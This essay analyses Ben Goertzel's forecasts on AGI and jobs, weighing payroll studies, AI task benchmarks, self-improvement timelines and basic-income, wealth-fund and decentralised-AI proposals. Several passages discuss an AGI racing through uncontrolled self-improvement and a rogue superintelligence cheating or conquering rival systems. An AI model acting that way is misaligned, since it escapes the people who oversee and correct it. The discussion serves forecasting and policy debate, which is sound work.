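Maria's comparative advantage guarantees that she could do something useful, but not that anyone would pay her enough to live on. An hour of her time frees half an hour of the AI's, so the firm will pay her no more than half an hour of AI time costs. If AI time costs $80 an hour, she can earn up to $40 an hour. If the price falls to $1.50, she can earn at most 75 cents, because the firm can rent a second AI worker to take the calls. Her comparative advantage has not changed, since she and the AI are as productive as before, but her job is obsolete wherever the legal minimum wage is above 75 cents an hour.

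Comparative advantage therefore protects wages only while AI labour is scarce or expensive. At Carlsmith's best guess of the brain's computing power, the AI chips that companies bought in the last quarter of 2025 could run about five million human-level workers. Working around the clock, they would supply as many hours as 21 million full-time employees, while the United States has roughly 160 million people in work. At Kurzweil's higher estimate, they would replace the hours of about two million employees. AI labour would be scarce at first, and many people would keep their wages for some time after AGI arrived, but a few years of chip production could end the scarcity.

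Khosla's answer to low wages is that AI will make goods so cheap that $10,000 might buy more in 2040 than $100,000 does today. But Genre and Parpais found that French companies expected no significant fall in their selling prices over the next three years. Rent would also be slow to fall, because AI cannot create more land in central Paris.

The historical argument that new jobs will replace lost ones has a similar weakness. The economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen write in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026) that in earlier waves of technology "the generality of human capability" kept people employed and raised real wages. A weaver who lost work to a loom could learn a job that no loom could do. AGI would have the same generality, so it might learn new jobs before displaced workers could.

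80,000 Hours' *How not to lose your job to AI* recommends learning skills that are hard for AI, complement it, produce things people could use far more of, and are hard for other people to learn. This advice is sensible for the next few years, but after human-level AGI, few purely mental skills would be hard for AI, and the skills that complement it would mostly be physical or depend on customers preferring a human.

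### His claim that AI could take 80 to 95 per cent of jobs without AGI

Goertzel has made a stronger claim about present-day AI than the one he made to Wells. In May 2023 he told AFP that people could probably make "maybe 80 percent of jobs" obsolete without AGI, using successors to ChatGPT that would follow "in the next few years". In early 2024 he told Koetsier that the figure might be 80, 90 or 95 per cent. Around mid-2025 he said on the Future of Life Institute Podcast that LLMs with minor additions could take over 95 per cent, though he called this a "big hand wavy figure".

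Goertzel was talking about what AI could do, so steady employment does not refute him, but it does show that very little of this has happened.

#### Employment since ChatGPT

The most detailed evidence is the American study by Brynjolfsson and his co-authors. They used ADP payroll records on between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month, at firms that ADP served continuously from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by exposure, meaning how much of the work LLMs could do or assist, and divided them into five equal groups. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment rose by about 6% in the whole sample and by about 4% in the most exposed group.

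Workers aged 22 to 25 did worse. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier, the gap was 15%. Firms were hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more, and the declines were concentrated in jobs where people mainly use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them.

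*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) suggests that AI is best at knowledge people have written down, the kind new graduates mostly have. Experienced workers also know things they learned through practice.

The three economists call these patterns descriptive rather than causal. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. Iscenko and Millet (2026), responding to an earlier version of the paper, argue that it is a mistake to blame AI. But a policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, cites other researchers who have found similar effects on young people's hiring in the United States and Britain. AI probably explains some of the gap, but nobody has reliably measured how much.

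In France, too, the Banque de France's *Generative AI* (October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more since late 2022 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29, and Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports a 28% fall in junior hiring in office jobs. But fewer people were also leaving their jobs, and total employment at firms that use AI intensively did not differ significantly from that at other firms.

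Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics ("StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline", November 2026). Hiring of young people had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that the Canadian job market had problems other than AI.

Economists who study whole economies see even less effect from AI. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) says that studies cannot yet determine AI's total effect, because too little time has passed and adoption is still modest. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, wrote that AI was "everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data". Rogelberg also reports a survey of thousands of senior executives, 90% of whom said that AI had had no effect on employment or productivity at their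 companies in the past three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% through 2029, which implies about 0.6% less labour by the year in which Goertzel expects AGI.

Layoff announcements are a poor guide to AI's effect on jobs. Jack Dorsey cited AI when he cut 40% of the staff at the payments company Block in early 2026. Narayanan says he and his co-author examined cases of software engineers supposedly losing their jobs to AI, and in every one the company was under financial pressure and found AI the more convenient explanation.

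#### Tests of AI on paid work

A better way to test Goertzel's claim is to give AI the work and see how well it does. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Patwardhan and others, in which AI systems matched or outperformed industry professionals nearly half the time on a set of economically valuable tasks. Two equally good professionals would each outperform the other about half the time, so the AI systems were not far from parity.

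However, the tasks were defined in advance, so someone had already done the part of the job that involves finding out what the client needs. Agents do worse on tests that require them to carry out a whole process by themselves. GPT-6 Astra, released more than a year after Goertzel put the figure at 95%, scored 41.4% on AutomationBench.

Goertzel was therefore partly right about the tasks AI could do but wrong about how many jobs it could replace. LLMs can do a large share of well-specified desk work, and his remark to AFP that nearly every job involving paperwork "should be automatable" may prove correct. But his figure of 80 per cent of all jobs must include many cooks, cleaners, carers and builders, and no successor to ChatGPT can replace them unless it has a body.

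Narayanan partly agrees. He thinks existing models could already transform the economy, and that the remaining barriers are integration, regulation, reliability and professional knowledge not yet available to the models. He expects removing these barriers to take a couple of decades. Goertzel thinks they will be removed within a few years, once the savings are large enough.

If Goertzel is right that systems short of AGI could do 95 per cent of jobs, then those jobs could become obsolete without it. Employers would be waiting for lower costs and new laws rather than for a more general intelligence, and workers would learn less from the date of AGI than his statement to Wells implies.

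### Lawyers before plumbers

Goertzel expects lawyers and graphic artists to lose their jobs before plumbers, electricians and research mathematicians. Part of this order was obvious to some people long ago. In 1988 Hans Moravec wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests, and very hard to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. Plumbers need those skills, and they use them in a different cramped space on each job. The American payroll data also fit this part of the order, since employment has held up better where workers rely on practical experience.

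It is doubtful that lawyers would be among the first to lose their jobs. LLMs can draft contracts and do much of a paralegal's work, but Narayanan points out that AI has also made it easier to file lawsuits, which creates more work for lawyers. Lawyers like the one in Goertzel's own story, who bills an hour for two minutes' work, profit from AI, at least until clients object. The trainees who used to do the drafting are more at risk.

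Graphic artists are a better example. Much of their work consists of single images for clients who want something cheap and good enough, and no law requires a human to make them. But Goertzel had earlier listed artists among the people AI would not replace. The two statements are compatible if he meant artists with a following in the earlier list and commercial illustrators when he spoke of graphic artists.

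Goertzel's prediction about research mathematicians has been the least accurate. Scott Aaronson reported that, seven months after the interview, AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis, while plumbers' jobs were as safe as before. That does not make mathematicians obsolete, because they also teach, choose problems and explain results, but proving theorems became automatable sooner than Goertzel's ordering of jobs implied.

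His order also leaves out age. In the American data, young workers in exposed occupations have fallen behind, but experienced workers have not. A 24-year-old in customer service may be at greater risk than a 50-year-old doing the same job.

### From AGI to superintelligence

Goertzel expects the first human-level AGI to improve itself to well above human level within six to twelve months. He told Koetsier that AGI differs in this way from aircraft, since the first successful flying machine did not go on to build better ones. His argument, which he set out most fully to Shapira, runs as follows:

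1. LLMs are already good at mathematics, programming and engineering, so a human-level AGI will be an excellent AI developer.
2. It will run on layers of software that people designed for their own convenience and never optimised for AGI. By rewriting them, it can make itself 10 to 100 times as efficient on the same chips.
3. If it started slightly above human level, this gain alone takes it well above.
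4. Over another year or two, it adjusts chip factories to make hardware better suited to AGI, and gains perhaps another factor of 100.

Goertzel thinks the main thing that would slow an AGI's jump beyond human level is its own caution. He would be careful about upgrading his own brain with a soldering iron, and he thinks an AGI might be careful about upgrading itself too. Without that caution, the jump might take a week. He fears that an arms race between the United States and China would remove it, because each side's AGI would have to upgrade itself faster than the other's. In about mid-2025, he had allowed one to three years for the whole jump.

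The efficiency gain is the most plausible part. Even Narayanan, who doubts most of this story, accepts that self-improvement could greatly increase speed and efficiency, because a computer can measure both and keep the changes that improve them. But removing inefficient layers of software probably wouldn't yield a factor of 100. If a program already uses 40% of its chips' peak speed, removing all the waste makes it at most 2.5 times as fast. The rest has to come from better algorithms, and finding those takes experiments, which was one of Erdil's reasons for doubting a rapid feedback loop.

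Efficiency also differs from intelligence. A system that becomes 100 times as efficient can run 100 times as fast or in 100 times as many copies. That would be very useful, since a hundred capable engineers can do things that one cannot. But a hundred average chess players conferring do not play like a world champion, and a hundred chemists still have to wait for a reaction to finish.

Narayanan's main objection is that many limits lie outside the laboratory. Developing a medical treatment often takes 10 to 15 years of clinical trials with thousands of people, and more thinking does not make patients respond sooner. Some tasks, such as predicting the weather precisely a year ahead, have limits that no intelligence can remove. He also distinguishes two meanings of "self-improvement". One is letting an LLM propose changes, testing them automatically and keeping the good ones, which he regards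 as a glorified version of existing methods. The other, which is far harder, is replacing the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of researchers worldwide whose ideas feed into AI.

This last point is a fair challenge to Goertzel's first step, because a human-level AGI has the ability of one very capable person, and no single person could have built the AGI. Goertzel can answer that its owners would run many thousands of copies, but they would need the chips to do so.

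Narayanan is less convincing when he argues that people with AI tools can stay ahead of AI acting alone. He reasons that tools and learning limit human performance more than biology does, so better AI also makes people more capable. The argument holds while the person contributes something, but in chess a human partner now adds little or nothing to the best programs. If an AGI thought 100 times as fast as its human partner, it would spend most of its time waiting for the partner's approval.

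A tenfold gain in efficiency within a year of AGI seems quite possible, but a system far more capable than any human at everything, including work that depends on slow experiments, seems unlikely that soon.

### Whether his two timetables fit together

The transition that Goertzel described to Wells would come between AGI and widespread job loss. AI Domain News mentions "a couple of years", though it is unclear whether that is his estimate of the transition or the writer's gloss on the wait for AGI. If the transition lasts two years, his forecasts give these dates:

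| Event | If AGI comes in April 2028 | If AGI comes in April 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly superhuman AI | October 2028 to April 2029 | October 2029 to April 2030 |
| Widespread job loss | April 2030 | April 2031 |
| "Way superhuman" AI | October 2029 to April 2031 | October 2030 to April 2032 |

Under either date for AGI, a superhuman system would exist for at least a year before most people lost their jobs. This gap is possible because a law firm can keep its billing methods however capable the machines become, and someone still has to build the robots. If institutions are as slow as Narayanan thinks, the gap could be much longer than two years.

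But it is hard to reconcile with Goertzel's account of why institutions change. He says they resist until AI is much better or much cheaper than people, and his self-improvement argument implies that it would become both within a year. With a 10- to 100-fold gain in efficiency, the chips sold in the last quarter of 2025 would do the work of 210 million to 2.1 billion full-time employees instead of 21 million. AI labour would no longer be scarce, and comparative advantage would stop protecting wages for most desk work. The release of ChatGPT, which he uses as a model for the transition, was not followed by any comparable change.

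In 2025 Goertzel seemed to recognise that a sudden loss of jobs is more consistent with a rapid step to superintelligence than the gradual transition he described to Wells. He said on the Future of Life Institute Podcast that he was leaning towards the writer Calum Chace's idea that jobs would disappear in one great wave, at around the time of the AGI breakthrough, when the savings became too large to ignore.

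It also makes his career advice harder to follow, because an accountant who began a three-year nursing degree on the day AGI arrived would qualify at least two years after the first superhuman system appeared.

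## Universal basic income and shared ownership as a response

Goertzel expects rich countries to replace lost wages with public money if most jobs become obsolete. In a 2023 interview with Fox News Digital (Lanum, in *Super AGI and the Matrix*), he said that once AI had eliminated 70 per cent of jobs, or even 30 per cent, he did not "see any choice in the developed world but free money" for the people who had lost them. He reasoned that the United States would not leave half its people homeless and could not put that many in prison. About two years later, he told crypto.news that a basic income becomes "almost inevitable in developed nations" once AGI can do any job.

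This is a prediction about what governments will have to do, not evidence that a basic income is the best policy. Money for people who have lost their jobs is not a UBI, because people still in work would not get it. If job losses of 30 per cent are enough to force governments to pay, they could have to start before AGI arrives, since Goertzel thinks lesser systems could take far more jobs than that.

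Goertzel does not expect the change to go smoothly. He told Fox that Western politicians would start dealing with the problem only when it hit them, and that he could not see how to avoid "a lot of very unpleasant mayhem" first. In his opinion article, he warns of a "lost generation" of mid-career professionals whose jobs disappear faster than they can retrain. Even if government payments are "almost inevitable," they could start years late and be too small to help these workers much.

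### Basic income, minimum income and dividends

Under the definition used by the Basic Income Earth Network, a charity that promotes the idea, a basic income must be paid to individuals rather than households, in cash rather than food vouchers, and must continue if the recipient finds a job. The definition doesn't set an amount.

A guaranteed minimum income only tops up people who fall below a set level. Suppose the level is $12,000 a year. Someone with no earnings gets $12,000, and someone who earns $9,000 gets $3,000, so both end up with $12,000 and the second gains nothing by working. Under a UBI of $12,000, the first would have $12,000 and the second $21,000 before tax. The minimum income costs much less but discourages low-paid work.

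A dividend on publicly owned capital can look just like a basic income to the person who receives it. Alaska invests part of its oil revenue in a fund and pays nearly every resident a share of the proceeds, usually between $1,000 and $2,000 a year. The amount depends on the fund and the legislature, and it is not set to cover a person's living costs.

### What it would cost in the United States

The Census Bureau put the number of American adults at about 267 million in 2024. Paying each of them $1,000 a month would cost $3.2 trillion a year. The federal government collected $4.9 trillion in the 2024 fiscal year, according to the Congressional Budget Office, and the country's output was about $29 trillion. The payments would equal 65% of federal revenue, or 11% of output.

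The government could end food stamps, cash aid for poor elderly and disabled people, the tax credit for low earners, unemployment benefits and family welfare, which together cost roughly $280 billion. That would bring the bill down to $2.9 trillion, or 60% of revenue and 10% of output. But a disabled person who now receives the maximum cash aid of $11,316 as well as food stamps could end up worse off.

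Social Security, the public pension and disability scheme, is much bigger. If the government deducted up to $12,000 from the benefits of each of the roughly 65 million adult recipients, it would save up to another $780 billion. The bill would then be about $2.1 trillion, or 44% of revenue and 7% of output. Most pensioners would gain nothing from the new payment.

These figures overstate the burden in one respect, because someone who receives $12,000 and pays $12,000 more in tax is no worse off, though the money appears in the budget as both spending and revenue. Even so, funding the payment at today's output would require the largest peacetime tax rise in American history.

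#### When output grows and wages shrink

AI could make the payment more affordable by raising output, while reducing the tax revenue that would fund it. According to *A Plan for Economic Security in an AI Future*, 84% of federal revenue comes from personal income and payroll taxes. Some of that is tax on dividends and capital gains rather than wages. If three quarters of income tax falls on wages, wages bear about $3.5 trillion of federal tax and everything else bears $1.4 trillion. Employees' pay is about $15 trillion, so the effective rates are about 23% on wages and 10% on the other $14 trillion of output.

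The table applies those two rates to some simple cases, ignoring any savings on existing benefits.

| Case | Output | Wages | Federal revenue | Cost of $12,000 each, as a share of revenue | Cost if the payment grows with output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $29 trillion | $15 trillion | $4.9 trillion | 65% | 65% |
| Wages halve, output stays the same | $29 trillion | $7.5 trillion | $3.9 trillion | 82% | 82% |
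| Wages halve, output doubles | $58 trillion | $7.5 trillion | $6.8 trillion | 47% | 94% |
| No wages, output doubles | $58 trillion | None | $5.8 trillion | 55% | 110% |

The last column matters because a payment that stayed at $12,000 while the economy doubled would leave its recipients further behind. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) argues that a fixed UBI would quickly become irrelevant in a growing economy, and suggests linking it to total output or the capital stock.

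At today's tax rates, then, a generous UBI would be unaffordable in the economy that Goertzel predicts. But in the last case, a 21% tax on all output would pay everyone $24,000 a year and leave $5.8 trillion for other government spending. That rate is slightly lower than the current tax rate on wages, so a country without jobs could afford a basic income if it taxed capital about as heavily as governments now tax work.

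Taxing capital that heavily is hard because companies can move their profits abroad far more easily than workers can move house. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) expect today's main taxes to lose their role one after another, starting with taxes on wages. Taxes on consumption would then raise most of the revenue. If AGI systems later absorb most of the economy's resources, people's consumption would become a small part of the economy, and only taxes on capital could still raise enough.

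The size of the tax needed also depends on its aim. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models an economy with two groups of workers, those AI replaces and those it makes more productive. As AI improves, the minimum tax that keeps the first group from losing out rises at first but eventually stops rising. Keeping the ratio between the two groups' incomes steady requires a tax that keeps rising as long as AI improves.

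### What cash trials have found

The largest American trial of unconditional cash tested the same $1,000 a month. OpenResearch, a non-profit partly funded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, recruited 3,000 low-income people aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois. For three years from late 2020, it paid $1,000 a month to 1,000 of them, chosen at random, and $50 a month to the other 2,000.

Eva Vivalt, Elizabeth Rhodes and their colleagues published the employment results in 2024. Excluding the payments, recipients' incomes fell by about $1,500 a year compared with the other group, or 13 cents for every extra dollar they received. Their labour market participation fell by 2 percentage points and their working week by about 1.3 hours. They spent most of the freed time on leisure and did not move into better jobs. Their mental health improved in the first year, but the gain had faded by the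 second.

Those effects are moderate. Most recipients kept working nearly as much as before, but the trial gives little support to the hope that cash would free people to retrain or find better work.

The longest trial is in rural Kenya, where the charity GiveDirectly pays every adult in 44 villages about 75 US cents a day for 12 years. Another 80 villages received the same daily amount for two years, 71 received a lump sum of about $500 per adult, and 100 received nothing. Abhijit Banerjee, Michael Faye and colleagues reported in 2023 on the first two years. People in the 12-year villages worked as much as those in the villages without payments, but moved from wage labour into their own businesses. The lump-sum villages did about as well as the 12-year villages. The two-year villages did noticeably worse, although they had received as much money by then as the 12-year villages.

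The promise of ten more years of payments therefore seems to have changed what people did with the money. That is encouraging for a permanent scheme, and a three-year trial cannot detect this effect.

Neither trial provides much evidence about an economy without jobs. They measure how people given cash choose between work and leisure when work is available, and that choice might not exist after AGI. A parent who cuts an evening shift can go back to it later, and the neighbours still have jobs, pay taxes and run shops. The money also came from outside the recipients' communities. Nobody in Texas paid higher taxes to fund the trial, and 1,000 recipients scattered over two states could not push up rents. Kenya's payments to whole villages are closer to universal, but the money still comes from donors elsewhere.

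The usual objection to a basic income is that it makes people work less. That objection would lose most of its force if employers no longer needed the labour, even though the effect on work is what trials have measured best. It would still matter a great deal during the transition, when hospitals needed nurses and no robot could replace them.

### Cash, services or a share of the capital

*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) compares the main proposals by how much control each gives people over the machines and companies that would produce most of the income.

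| Proposal | What a person gets | Who controls the capital |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Gifts from the owners | The owners |
| Universal basic services | Free food, housing, care and so on | Private owners, whom the state taxes and regulates |
| Universal basic income | Cash | Private owners, whom the state taxes and regulates |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Dividends, or services paid for by the fund | The state, as a shareholder |
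| Universal basic capital | Shares of their own and the dividends on them | Each citizen, as a shareholder |
| Basic capital with "kill switches" | Equipment that its owner can shut down | Each citizen, physically |

The kill switches are a thought experiment. Workers have had political power partly because they could strike, and a population that does no work has no labor to withhold. If each citizen could switch off a few machines, people would get some of that power back. Trammell and Ho admit that the idea sounds cartoonish and that careless versions would be immensely dangerous.

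There is serious doubt about whether a basic income would last. Democracy and the welfare state grew up when elites needed educated, healthy workers. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* argues that cheap AI labour removes one of the main forces that make countries work for their citizens, so there might be less redistribution in the future than there is now. Trammell and Ho think this may be too fatalistic, because every developed country already makes large transfers to the old, the disabled and the destitute, whose labour employers value little. That is a good reply, but today's pensioners can vote, and so can their children and grandchildren, who work and expect to retire themselves.

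People could buy shares with their basic income, but Trammell and Ho give three reasons why the state might do it for them: many people would save too little or invest badly, concentrated control could harm everyone else, and a large fund can invest more cheaply and in companies closed to small savers. A fund also receives its dividends wherever a company moves, which avoids the problem of taxing profits that go abroad.

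Timing is another reason to favour shared ownership. In their 2025 essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel argue that saving by the rich makes incomes diverge only when capital can replace labour. Until now capital and labour have mostly complemented each other, so more machines raised the demand for workers, but advanced AI would end that. A government that wanted to buy shares for its citizens would do better to buy them before AGI raised their price.

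#### What the AI companies propose

Sam Altman has moved in this direction. Knight (2026), in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*, reports that he told The Atlantic in May that he no longer thinks fixed cash payments are enough on their own. He now favours public wealth funds or "universal basic compute", a personal share of the world's AI computing power. Computing power would be an odd source of income, because a fixed amount loses about a third of its price each year as chips get cheaper, and the holder would need a growing share to keep the same income. Altman's company also sells what the shares would buy.

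Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, still puts cash first, but only if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour. In the essay that Knight quotes, he suggests paying for long-term income support with taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher tax on capital gains. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* makes the response depend on how severe the damage is. In its 10% scenario, the priority is bigger unemployment insurance, along with transition support for the worst-hit industries. The company would turn to basic income, sovereign wealth funds or shared equity only if unemployment were unprecedented, and it says it is less certain of the right answers there. It is sensible to wait for evidence before spending, but if Goertzel is right that jobs would go in one great wave, a government that also waited to design the system would start too late.

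In *Economic Policy for AGI*, an essay for Google's DeepMind Institute, Jacobs and Imas (2026) assess eleven policies on welfare, how much agency and democratic power each gives people, whether it would work across different economic futures, and whether a government could carry it out. These criteria are better than cost alone, because a policy that suits a world without jobs may do harm in a world that still has them.

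A Google DeepMind paper with the same title, *Economic Policy for AGI*, considers 24 measures and recommends building on a negative income tax. Suppose the guarantee is $12,000 and the payment falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned. Someone with no income gets $12,000, someone who earns $10,000 gets $7,000, and payments stop at $24,000. Unlike the simple minimum income, this always leaves a person better off for working. The paper calls its strategy "least regret", and the arithmetic supports that description. While most people have jobs, few qualify and the cost is modest. If jobs disappear, nearly everyone without capital qualifies for the full amount, and the scheme becomes close to a UBI without a new law. The paper's ranking of the measures deserves less weight, since it came from an automated evaluation and not from any country's experience.

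#### Whether to slow the layoffs

None of these payments gives a company a reason to keep its staff. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models why companies might automate so much that they hurt their own profits. Suppose ten firms sell to one another's workers, and one firm saves $40 by replacing a $100 worker with $60 of AI. The worker then spends $80 less, spread evenly across the ten firms. The firm that made the cut loses only $8 in sales, so it gains $32, while the other nine lose $72 between them. If all ten do the same, each saves $40 but loses $80 in sales, so all are worse off.

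In the model, a basic income gives every firm more customers, but a firm still saves $40 and loses $8 by laying off workers, so the layoffs continue. A tax on profits doesn't change that decision either. Retraining and giving workers shares partly help, while a tax on automation fixes the problem completely because it charges each firm for the losses it causes the others.

The argument assumes that the $60 isn't spent at the same ten firms. If the AI company's owners and employees spent it there, most of the loss would disappear. An automation tax would also require inspectors to distinguish machines that replace workers from machines that help them, which would be hard, and it would delay the cheap goods that are supposed to make everybody richer.

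### Whether falling prices would be enough

Some economists and investors think those cheap goods could achieve much of what redistribution would. Jang, in *A free market solution to AI benefit sharing*, proposes that central banks keep total spending in the economy on a steady path. If AI then doubled the quantity of goods while spending hardly grew, prices would roughly halve, and everyone with money could buy about twice as much without any new tax. Khosla similarly predicts very cheap goods.

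Lower prices do not help a person with no income. They would make a basic income cheaper to provide, but somebody would still have to provide it.

Prices would not fall evenly, because land would stay scarce. Take a household that spends $14,000 a year on rent and $26,000 on everything else. If its rent stayed the same and the price of everything else fell by 90%, the household would still need $16,600, more than a single $12,000 payment, and 84% of that would go on rent. Electricity might also stay expensive if data centres kept bidding for it, at least until there were enough power stations.

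Human attention may also remain scarce. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with Alex Imas and the economist Phil Trammell, discusses the "relational sector", meaning services in which the person is part of what the customer buys. In Korinek's slides for the Bank of England, machine-made goods get steadily cheaper while the "human touch" becomes the bottleneck. This is better news than scarce land, because everyone is born with some attention to sell and few people are born with land.

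Scarcity also limits what a basic income can do. If every tenant in a crowded city gets $1,000 a month and nobody builds more homes, landlords can take part of the money by raising rents. A land tax would recover some of it, since owners cannot avoid the tax by moving their land abroad.

### Poor countries

Goertzel considers a basic income "almost inevitable" only in rich countries. He told Fox that places such as Afghanistan and much of sub-Saharan Africa might not have the money for a basic income, and that AI would meanwhile take their factory and outsourcing jobs. He imagined half the world farming for subsistence while the other half lived on a basic income and played video games at home.

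Even a small basic income would be difficult for Kenya to fund. The country has roughly 30 million adults, so paying each of them the 75 cents a day of the GiveDirectly trial would cost about $8 billion a year, or around 7% of the country's output and 40% of its government's revenue. The burden is close to that of the American scheme after savings, but each adult would receive $274 a year instead of $12,000. Governments with large debts are even less able to fund such payments, and Grigorian (2026), in *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, finds that public debt is already high across much of the developing world.

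The same payment to all of sub-Saharan Africa's adults, roughly 650 million people, would cost about $180 billion a year, or only a quarter of one per cent of rich countries' output. Goertzel is therefore right to blame politics more than a shortage of money. Official aid from all donors to all poor countries came to only slightly more than $180 billion in 2024, which supports his view that rich countries have a "very limited appetite" for paying.

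Goertzel's picture of the jobs is too uniform. *AI could help developing countries reduce inequality* (Roy, 2026) reports a World Bank finding that the share of jobs exposed to generative AI is over three times as high in rich countries as in poorer ones. Chatbots don't threaten the work of farmers who till by hand. Export services are the exception, and in *Six takes on AI and global development*, Tadepalli (2026) considers call centres and back-office work finished as a route to growth. He thinks poor countries will grow by importing AI-equipped machines, such as self-driving tractors and crop-spraying drones. Their main obstacle would be paying for them.

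A tax on AI use might help a little. *Token Taxes* proposes a surcharge on each sale of a model's output, which the customer's country could collect even if the model runs abroad. If Kenyan companies spent $100 million on American AI, a 10% surcharge would raise $10 million. The tax would fund very little basic income, because poor countries buy little AI, and it would make AI more expensive for the businesses that need it to catch up.

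### Goertzel's case for decentralised AI

Goertzel proposes more than cash payments. In his opinion article, he calls for safety nets and "universal AI access", and he wants AGI itself to run on his alliance's decentralised network. The world would then have an AGI without a controlling owner, rather than a system that taxes AGI's owners and shares out the proceeds.

The code would be open, so anyone could run, study or change it. A customer's AI assistant would use ASI tokens to pay other AI agents for help, and the tokens would go to the people who had supplied the software and the computers. Goertzel told Shapira that the network should draw on the processors in "everyone's phone and laptop" as well as on server farms. He does not expect to raise more money than OpenAI or Anthropic, but hopes a large community of volunteer and paid developers can beat them, as the free operating system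 Linux beat many commercial rivals. He gave crypto.news the example of an AGI running on machines in 50 countries, which people could adapt to translate African languages or to study ageing.

His main reason is fear of who would otherwise control AGI. Koetsier, in *AGI*, lists the contenders as Goertzel sees them: China's government and companies together, the American government, the American technology giants, and an open-source coalition as the dark horse. Goertzel thinks the most dangerous time will be between the first human-level AGI and superintelligence, when the systems are still weak enough for people to use them for their own ends. He asked Shapira which was worse, many groups in every country each with its own AGI, or Trump, Xi Jinping and Putin each controlling a large one. He said a benevolent world government would be pleasant, but he does not expect one in the next few years.

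The fear is reasonable, and the AI companies' own proposals do not dispel it. A basic income that depends on a handful of firms paying their taxes is only as safe as the government's power over those firms. Open code would at least give people an alternative if an owner raised prices or cut them off.

The plan looks much weaker as a way to spread income. A billion phones, each performing a trillion operations a second, would supply about a fifth of the AI computing power that companies bought in the last quarter of 2025. An H100 chip does about a thousand times the work of such a phone and costs around 74 cents an hour to own. At that price, a phone running day and night would earn its owner about $6.50 a year before electricity costs. Large models also have to pass data constantly between chips. An H100 can exchange up to 900 gigabytes a second with neighbouring chips, about 72,000 times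 as much as a 100-megabit home connection carries. Data-centre owners would get most of the work and most of the tokens.

Tokens can become concentrated, like shares. People with savings can buy more of them, early buyers gain the most if the network succeeds, and someone who loses a job and has no savings or hardware gets nothing. The network could give every adult the same number of tokens, as a kind of universal basic capital, but it would first have to verify that each account belonged to a different living person. A network without an owner is also hard to tax, so its success could undermine the basic income that Goertzel expects governments to pay.

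Shapira could not see how a balance of power would hold if many independent groups all had superhuman AI, since one of them might try to conquer the rest. Goertzel answered that superintelligences could share their thoughts directly and would find cooperation more efficient than conflict, because agents that share ideas can solve more problems than agents that hide them. That may be true of the group as a whole, but one member could still do better by cheating. Goertzel conceded that a rogue system was more likely in the earlier period, which worries him most.

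Open access makes that period harder to manage. A company that finds criminals using its model to design a weapon can close their accounts and change the model, but nobody can recall open code from thousands of computers. Goertzel told crypto.news that leaders such as Trump, Xi or Putin could "fork" a decentralised AGI (copy it and develop it separately) for military purposes. They would also have far more computing power to run it than the volunteers. Decentralisation would then have given the system to the rulers he wanted to keep it from, and his case depends on everyone else having it too.
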